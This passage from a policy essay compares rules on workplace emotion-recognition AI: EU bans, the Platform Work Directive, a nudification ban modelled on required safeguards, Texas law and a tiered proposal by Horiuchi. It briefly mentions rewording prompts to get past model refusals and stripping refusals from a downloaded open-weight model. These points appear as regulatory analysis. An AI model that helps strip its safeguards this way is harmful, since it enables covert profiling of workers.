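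Even so, the drug trade leaves more evidence than emotion recognition software does. Police can seize a packet, and a laboratory can identify what is in it. Users know they have taken something, and doctors see some of them in hospital. A worker whose voice has been scored for anger has no symptoms, and an inspector who seizes the software still has to show that its output is a conclusion about emotion. British courts never had to settle a similar question about laughing gas, because everyone agreed on what it did.

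## Would a different kind of rule be harder to evade?

Britain had a list of banned drugs, and sellers evaded it with unlisted molecules. When Britain also banned substances based on their effects, sellers turned to the exemptions instead. If the emotion-recognition bans were reworded, companies would probably also switch to another way of evading them. A different rule is better only if the remaining ways to evade it are less useful to companies or easier for officials to catch.

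An employer might run software over a job applicant's covering letter and old online posts, score her as "emotionally unstable" and turn her down. On the European Commission's reading, the EU ban does not cover the score, because her writing is not biometric data. California's ban does not seem to cover job applicants at all.

### Banning the data

The EU already has a broader rule for one group of workers. Its Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, covers people who find work through apps for services such as food delivery and ride-hailing. Article 7(1)(a) bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to "process any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of these people. Article 7(1)(e) also forbids processing any personal data to infer such a state.

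This rule is wider than the AI Act's ban in several ways:

- It covers any personal data, so it makes no difference whether software analyses a courier's voice or her chat messages.
- The word "psychological", which the AI Act's negotiators dropped, plausibly takes in stress, boredom and concentration.
- It protects self-employed couriers as well as employees, and it applies from the start of recruitment.
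- It has no exemption for medical or safety reasons. The preamble also rules out consent as a basis for processing workers' data, because people who depend on a platform often cannot refuse.

A delivery platform that scored the applicant would probably break this rule. Its best defence would be that instability is a lasting trait and the directive mentions only a "state". But Article 7(1)(e) also forbids inferring a person's health or disability, and a score for emotional instability comes close to doing that.

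The strongest argument for the directive is that it combines the ban with disclosure. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives in writing which categories of data their systems monitor and who receives the data. Applicants must get this information before recruitment starts. A platform that secretly scored anger would have to leave the score out of a document that a union could check against workers' own data. These duties still apply if the platform hires an outside company to run the system. The AI Act's duty to tell workers about high-risk systems does not yet apply.

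Taken literally, the directive forbids some harmless and even useful processing. If a passenger writes in a review that her driver seemed furious, the review contains personal data on his emotional state, and platforms use software to handle reviews. A courier who reports harassment may write that she was terrified, and software may sort her complaint by urgency. The preamble calls for effective channels for such reports. A court would probably permit both uses, but the text provides little basis for doing so. It is also unclear whether a ride-hailing app may check its drivers for drowsiness, since tiredness could count as a psychological state or a matter of health.

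The rule covers only platforms, so the easiest way to avoid it is not to be one. To count as a platform, a company has to provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly online, and organise individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, using automated monitoring or decision-making. An insurer that scores applicants for office jobs doesn't meet this definition, so it can do things the rule forbids delivery apps to do.

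Platforms can also put another company between themselves and their workers. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, describe subcontracting in German food delivery as a structural problem and support banning it. Article 3 of the directive requires member states to give subcontracted workers equal protection, but lets each state decide how. If a state does this badly, a subcontractor that scores its couriers' voices for emotion could argue that the directive's ban binds only the platform.

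A directive requires member states to pass laws, and it generally cannot impose duties on a private company until they do. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). The day before, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia were ready, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that four countries met the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

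In most of the EU, a courier cannot yet rely on the new rule against her platform, though she can still use the AI Act and the GDPR. Existing data protection law can lead to large fines. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems, whereas no authority appears to have fined anyone under the AI Act's emotion ban.

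### Making sellers prevent misuse

The same image generator can draw a landscape or make a fake nude of a classmate, just as the same chatbot can summarise a meeting or judge the moods of the people in it. EU lawmakers faced this problem in 2026, when they banned AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced it in its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included an equivalent ban.

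Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. A provider may not put a system on the market in either of two situations:

- **Purpose.** Making such material "is the intended purpose of the AI system".
- **Missing safeguards.** The system's design makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent it and correct reported misuse.

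A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material". Accidental images do not count.

In the preamble, European Union lawmakers give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

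Under this wording, a provider does not break the law just because its model has a dangerous capability, but it can't protect itself by staying silent about that capability. The emotion ban leaves this question to the Commission's Guidelines. Only the part about purpose is an absolute ban, because a general image generator is legal if it has good enough safeguards.

Suppose lawmakers rewrote the emotion ban in the same way, and a software firm sold employers a meeting assistant that can detect unhappiness in people's voices. The firm would have to make the assistant refuse questions about colleagues' moods, test whether rewording a question gets past the refusal, and fix the gaps that customers report. A manager who exploited a gap would break the ban herself. If a meeting summary mentioned, unprompted, that someone seemed frustrated, the manager would not be at fault, but the firm might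 be if such remarks appeared regularly.

This would be a real improvement for products sold to employers, but it would help less with general chatbots. A filter can detect that an image shows a naked person, although it may struggle to tell whether that person consented. But nothing in the sentence "he sounds frustrated" marks it as illegal, and a chatbot company that blocked it for everyone would prevent many harmless uses.

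The nudification ban also leaves room for evasion. It covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble excludes partly nude images that keep the intimate parts covered. An app that shows a colleague in her underwear without her consent therefore seems to fall outside the ban. Providers and regulators will also argue about what counts as "adequate". The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

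The definition of a provider leaves other gaps. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification tool on a page about a named person. The owner of such a page may not supply an AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

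An employer with a capable engineer could likewise download an open-weight speech model, remove its refusals and run it on the company's own computers. The employer would still break an emotion ban drafted on this pattern, but neither the model provider nor the staff would know.

### Punishing bad intentions

Texas prohibits the use of AI for certain aims, but does not ban emotion recognition. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, adopted in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, such as people of a particular race. A worse outcome for one group is not enough to prove this intent. For some other harms, such as infringing constitutional rights, the prohibition applies only if causing the harm is the developer's or deployer's "sole intent".

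Supporters can make a good case for such a rule. A developer who builds a useful product in good faith does not become liable just because a stranger abuses it. The rule also needs no definition of emotion, biometric data or workplace, so a vendor gains nothing by renaming an anger score or switching from voice to text. It also does not become outdated when a new kind of sensor or model arrives.

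But it would do little for the applicant. Suppose the software rejects applicants from one ethnic group at twice the rate of others because it has learned to treat their style of writing as unstable. Texas would have to show that the employer or the vendor wanted that result. The employer could reply that it only wanted calm staff, which may well be true. A company that has never tested its software for bias is also safer than one that tested it, found a problem and carried on, because the test results are evidence of what the second company knew.

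Where the statute requires a sole intent, a company can avoid liability by having any other purpose. Enforcement is also lenient, since only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and a company first gets 60 days to correct the violation.

These weaknesses come from asking whether a company meant to cause harm. It is much easier to show that a company wanted a particular kind of information. If an employer has bought an anger score and its managers read it every Monday, those facts show that it wanted to know who was angry, without any proof of malice. California's ban on using AI tools "for" recognising emotional states can work this way, and so can the purpose test in the nudification ban.

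### Regulating the conclusion, whatever the data

Horiuchi's proposal starts from the conclusion that software draws about a person. Horiuchi builds on UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which is not binding. It asks countries to apply the same ethical principles to every kind of data that allows inferences about mental states. The recommendation does not explain how a law should do that, so Horiuchi supplies a trigger with three parts:

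1. Technology produces or substantially shapes a score, label, alert or other representation.
2. Somebody presents it or uses it as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, pays attention, intends or is psychologically disposed.
3. It can be linked to an identifiable person.

The trigger applies even if the conclusion is wrong. A vendor also cannot avoid it by calling the output "engagement" or "risk", because the documentation, interface, instructions to managers and actual use can all show what the output means. If a dashboard counts frowns and displays instructions for supervisors to treat ten of them as a sign of frustration, the frown count is covered.

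The rule does not cover a system merely because it has a general ability to infer mental states, which protects the makers of general-purpose models. It also does not cover a human manager's unaided impressions, or raw measurements such as heart rate until someone treats them as a sign of anxiety or mood.

Seven questions then determine how strict the rules are:

1. Does the trigger apply?
2. Does the system act on the person in a closed loop without her consent? (A closed loop infers a mental state and uses it to change something important, such as medical treatment, with no independent human decision in between.)
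3. Is any part of the process hidden from her?
4. Does the result feed into a major decision, for example about a job, a school place or a loan?
5. Would refusing cost her something substantial, with no equivalent alternative?
6. Is there a special reason for care, such as an invasive sensor, continuous monitoring or a vulnerable person?
7. Could the system foreseeably make a serious mistake that is hard to undo?

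If the answer to question 1 is "no", the remaining questions don't apply. Otherwise, a "yes" to question 4, 5 or 7 puts a permitted use in Tier 3, which has the heaviest duties. A "yes" to question 6 but not to 4, 5 or 7 puts it in Tier 2, and all other permitted uses fall into Tier 1.

Horiuchi would also prohibit two kinds of practice by default. The first is the non-consensual closed loop. The second is any inference that meets all three of these conditions: it is hidden or the person can't realistically refuse it; it concerns a "core attribute" such as mental health, religion or intention; and it serves a major decision or personalised manipulation. Anyone seeking an exception would have to show legal authority, necessity, proportionality and the lack of a milder method, and obtain independent authorisation.

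Horiuchi puts his own version of the applicant's case in Tier 3, whether the score comes from a wearable sensor or from her writing. But small changes in the facts can move the applicant's case into the prohibited category:

| What happens to the applicant | Decisive answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The employer tells her about the score and offers an equivalent route without it | Major decision | Tier 3 |
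| The employer hides the score, which reveals only an ordinary personality trait | Hidden; major decision | Tier 3, and the employer breaches its duty to disclose |
| The employer hides the score, which reveals a mental vulnerability | Hidden; core attribute; major decision | Prohibited by default |
| The employer tells her, but refusing would end an application she cannot easily replace, and the score reveals a mental vulnerability | Costly refusal; core attribute; major decision | Prohibited by default |

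In Tier 3, the employer would have to validate the score for use in hiring, submit to independent review, give a human reviewer real authority to disregard the score, and offer applicants an alternative that doesn't use it where feasible. A works council or regulator would also have to be able to look for patterns across all applicants, since one rejected person can rarely see them.

The answers in the last row depend heavily on judgement. Most applicants who refuse an employer's test lose their chance at the job, but many could apply elsewhere. Emotional instability could count as a "vulnerability-revealing" trait, which Horiuchi treats as a core attribute, or as one of the ordinary personality estimates that he leaves out. An employer classifying its own software would choose the milder answer to both questions. The practitioners Schnitzer and colleagues watched often misclassified systems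 under the simpler AI Act, even without an obvious motive.

The proposal would also be weaker than the present ban in the ban's central case. Horiuchi does not count every momentary reaction as a core attribute, so a call centre that openly scored its agents' anger and used the scores for bonuses would probably fall into Tier 3, where it could keep scoring them if it met the duties. Horiuchi avoids this result by leaving stricter laws in place. His model therefore works better as an addition to Article 5 that would cover inference from text than as a replacement for it.

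One objection to Horiuchi's proposal is that a law about "mental-state inference" could make doubtful scores look like facts about people's minds. He replies that his trigger creates a duty to justify a score but does not certify it, so a court could still reject the score. Another objection is that the law should regulate only harmful acts, such as secretly manipulating someone. He accepts this wherever lawmakers can define the act directly, but argues that scores can circulate between companies before anyone uses them, and that somebody should be responsible for them in the meantime.

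He largely concedes that his thresholds are arbitrary. Nobody has tested the tiers on real cases. He also warns that a country without competent reviewers should not authorise riskier uses just because it has a set of questions to follow. This is a serious limitation because most EU countries are late in passing even their platform work laws.

### How the rules treat the same score

The table assumes that the applicant's score came from her writing and that the employer wanted it for choosing staff. The third row is hypothetical because no legislature has written a rule on emotions modeled on the nudification ban.

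| Rule | Is the score legal? | What an official would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on emotion inference | Yes, on the Commission's reading | That written text counts, contrary to the Guidelines |
| Platform Work Directive, once in national law | Probably not if a platform is recruiting; otherwise outside the rule | That the company is a platform, and that the score concerns her psychological state, health or disability |
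| Nudification-style ban, extended to inferring workers' and applicants' mental traits from any data | No | That the employer wanted the inference; for the vendor, that it sold the software for this or failed to prevent it |
| Texas statute | Yes, unless someone meant to discriminate unlawfully | What the employer or vendor intended |
| Horiuchi's proposal | Only with heavy duties, or prohibited by default | Whether she knew, what refusal would cost her and how sensitive the score is |

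The third row gives the simplest answer because its scope includes text, applicants and traits. But such a broad ban on inferring mental states at work could also make it illegal for an office worker to ask a chatbot whether her own email sounds angry or a colleague's reply was sarcastic, or for an employer to filter messages for threats. Lawmakers could limit the ban to employers who seek information about identifiable staff or applicants, which would exclude the worker who checks her own email. The threat filter would remain a difficult case because it protects some employees by judging the mental states of others.

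To close the gaps in the emotion ban without starting again, lawmakers could extend it to all personal data and require written disclosure, as the directive does, and require sellers to prevent foreseeable misuse, as the nudification ban does. They would then need a narrow exception for aids that a worker requests for herself. Such a rule would deal with relabelling, transcripts and office assistants better than Article 5 does. It would not stop a manager from drawing her own conclusions from a lawful count of raised voices, and no rule about AI could do that without also forbidding the count.

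### Wider bans or duties that rise with the risk

Rights groups want to widen the bans and remove exemptions. Amnesty International asked for a ban wherever human rights are at stake, and EPIC wanted no exceptions. Their best argument is that every condition in a ban gives a company something to dispute, and companies have more lawyers than workers do. This argument applies well to the safety exemption, but it is much weaker for the medical exemption, because removing that would take useful tools away from some disabled workers.

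Developers want duties that rise with the risk. CCIA Europe suggested moving specific harmful uses of emotion recognition to the high-risk tier. On this view, lawmakers can't foresee every use, so they should let companies show that a particular product is accurate, necessary and properly supervised. For the office worker's email, a broad ban would be plainly worse than a duty proportionate to the risk. But someone has to check the companies' claims, and the EU's high-risk duties, which would make companies document those claims, have not yet taken effect.

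Defenders of bans argue that a clear rule deters companies before anyone suffers. A call-centre agent only has to show that her employer inferred her emotions, not that her anger score was wrong or cost her a bonus. Michael McNamara, who helped lead Parliament's work on the nudification ban, made a similar argument when it took effect. According to TechCentral.ie, he objected that victims had previously been "left to seek a remedy" after finding an image, and said that the ban stops the harm at source.

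The emotion bans only partly deliver this advantage. The agent doesn't have to prove harm, but she still has to suspect that software is scoring her. Shultz and colleagues criticise the EU's older rules on sexual deepfakes because they depend on victims finding the material and reporting it. The same criticism applies to the emotion bans, unless inspectors look for breaches on their own initiative.

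Part of the dispute is about values. Developers mostly address the concern about wrong inferences, by promising testing and accuracy. Rights groups and many defenders of bans also object to correct inferences, and they think a more accurate anger score makes matters worse. A study of accuracy could settle the dispute only for people who care mainly about errors.

The rest of the dispute is about facts, and researchers could investigate much of it:

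- **Did vendors drop the function or move it?** Researchers could buy the leading call-centre products each year, play them the same recordings and examine every output. If vendors have removed emotion scores altogether, the present ban works better than its critics expect. If they now score transcripts, the case for covering all data becomes much stronger.
- **Who uses the exemptions?** Authorities could ask employers to report each medical or safety use and the evidence behind it. If hardly any safety system has prevented an accident that simpler measures would have missed, lawmakers could remove the safety exemption at little cost. A few convincing cases would justify keeping a narrow one.
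- **Do risk-based duties change products?** From December 2027, companies that score customers' emotions will have to test and document their systems. Developers would gain strong evidence if this testing led companies to withdraw or repair products that failed. If the paperwork grew and the products stayed the same, defenders of bans would gain it.
- **Which rule costs less to enforce?** Authorities could publish the staff time that each case takes. A ban should be cheaper because officials need not weigh an employer's reasons, but disputes over what counts as an emotion might use up the saving.

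Because countries are starting to apply the Platform Work Directive at different times, the same delivery company may now face its rule on emotional data in Italy but not in Germany. Couriers in both countries can use the GDPR to request their data, so a union could collect the answers and see whether the company keeps psychological scores in only one country. The comparison would be imperfect because the company may run the same software everywhere and may answer requests incompletely. If it stopped scoring couriers in both countries when the Italian law took effect, researchers would wrongly conclude that the rule had made no difference, unless they also had data from before then.
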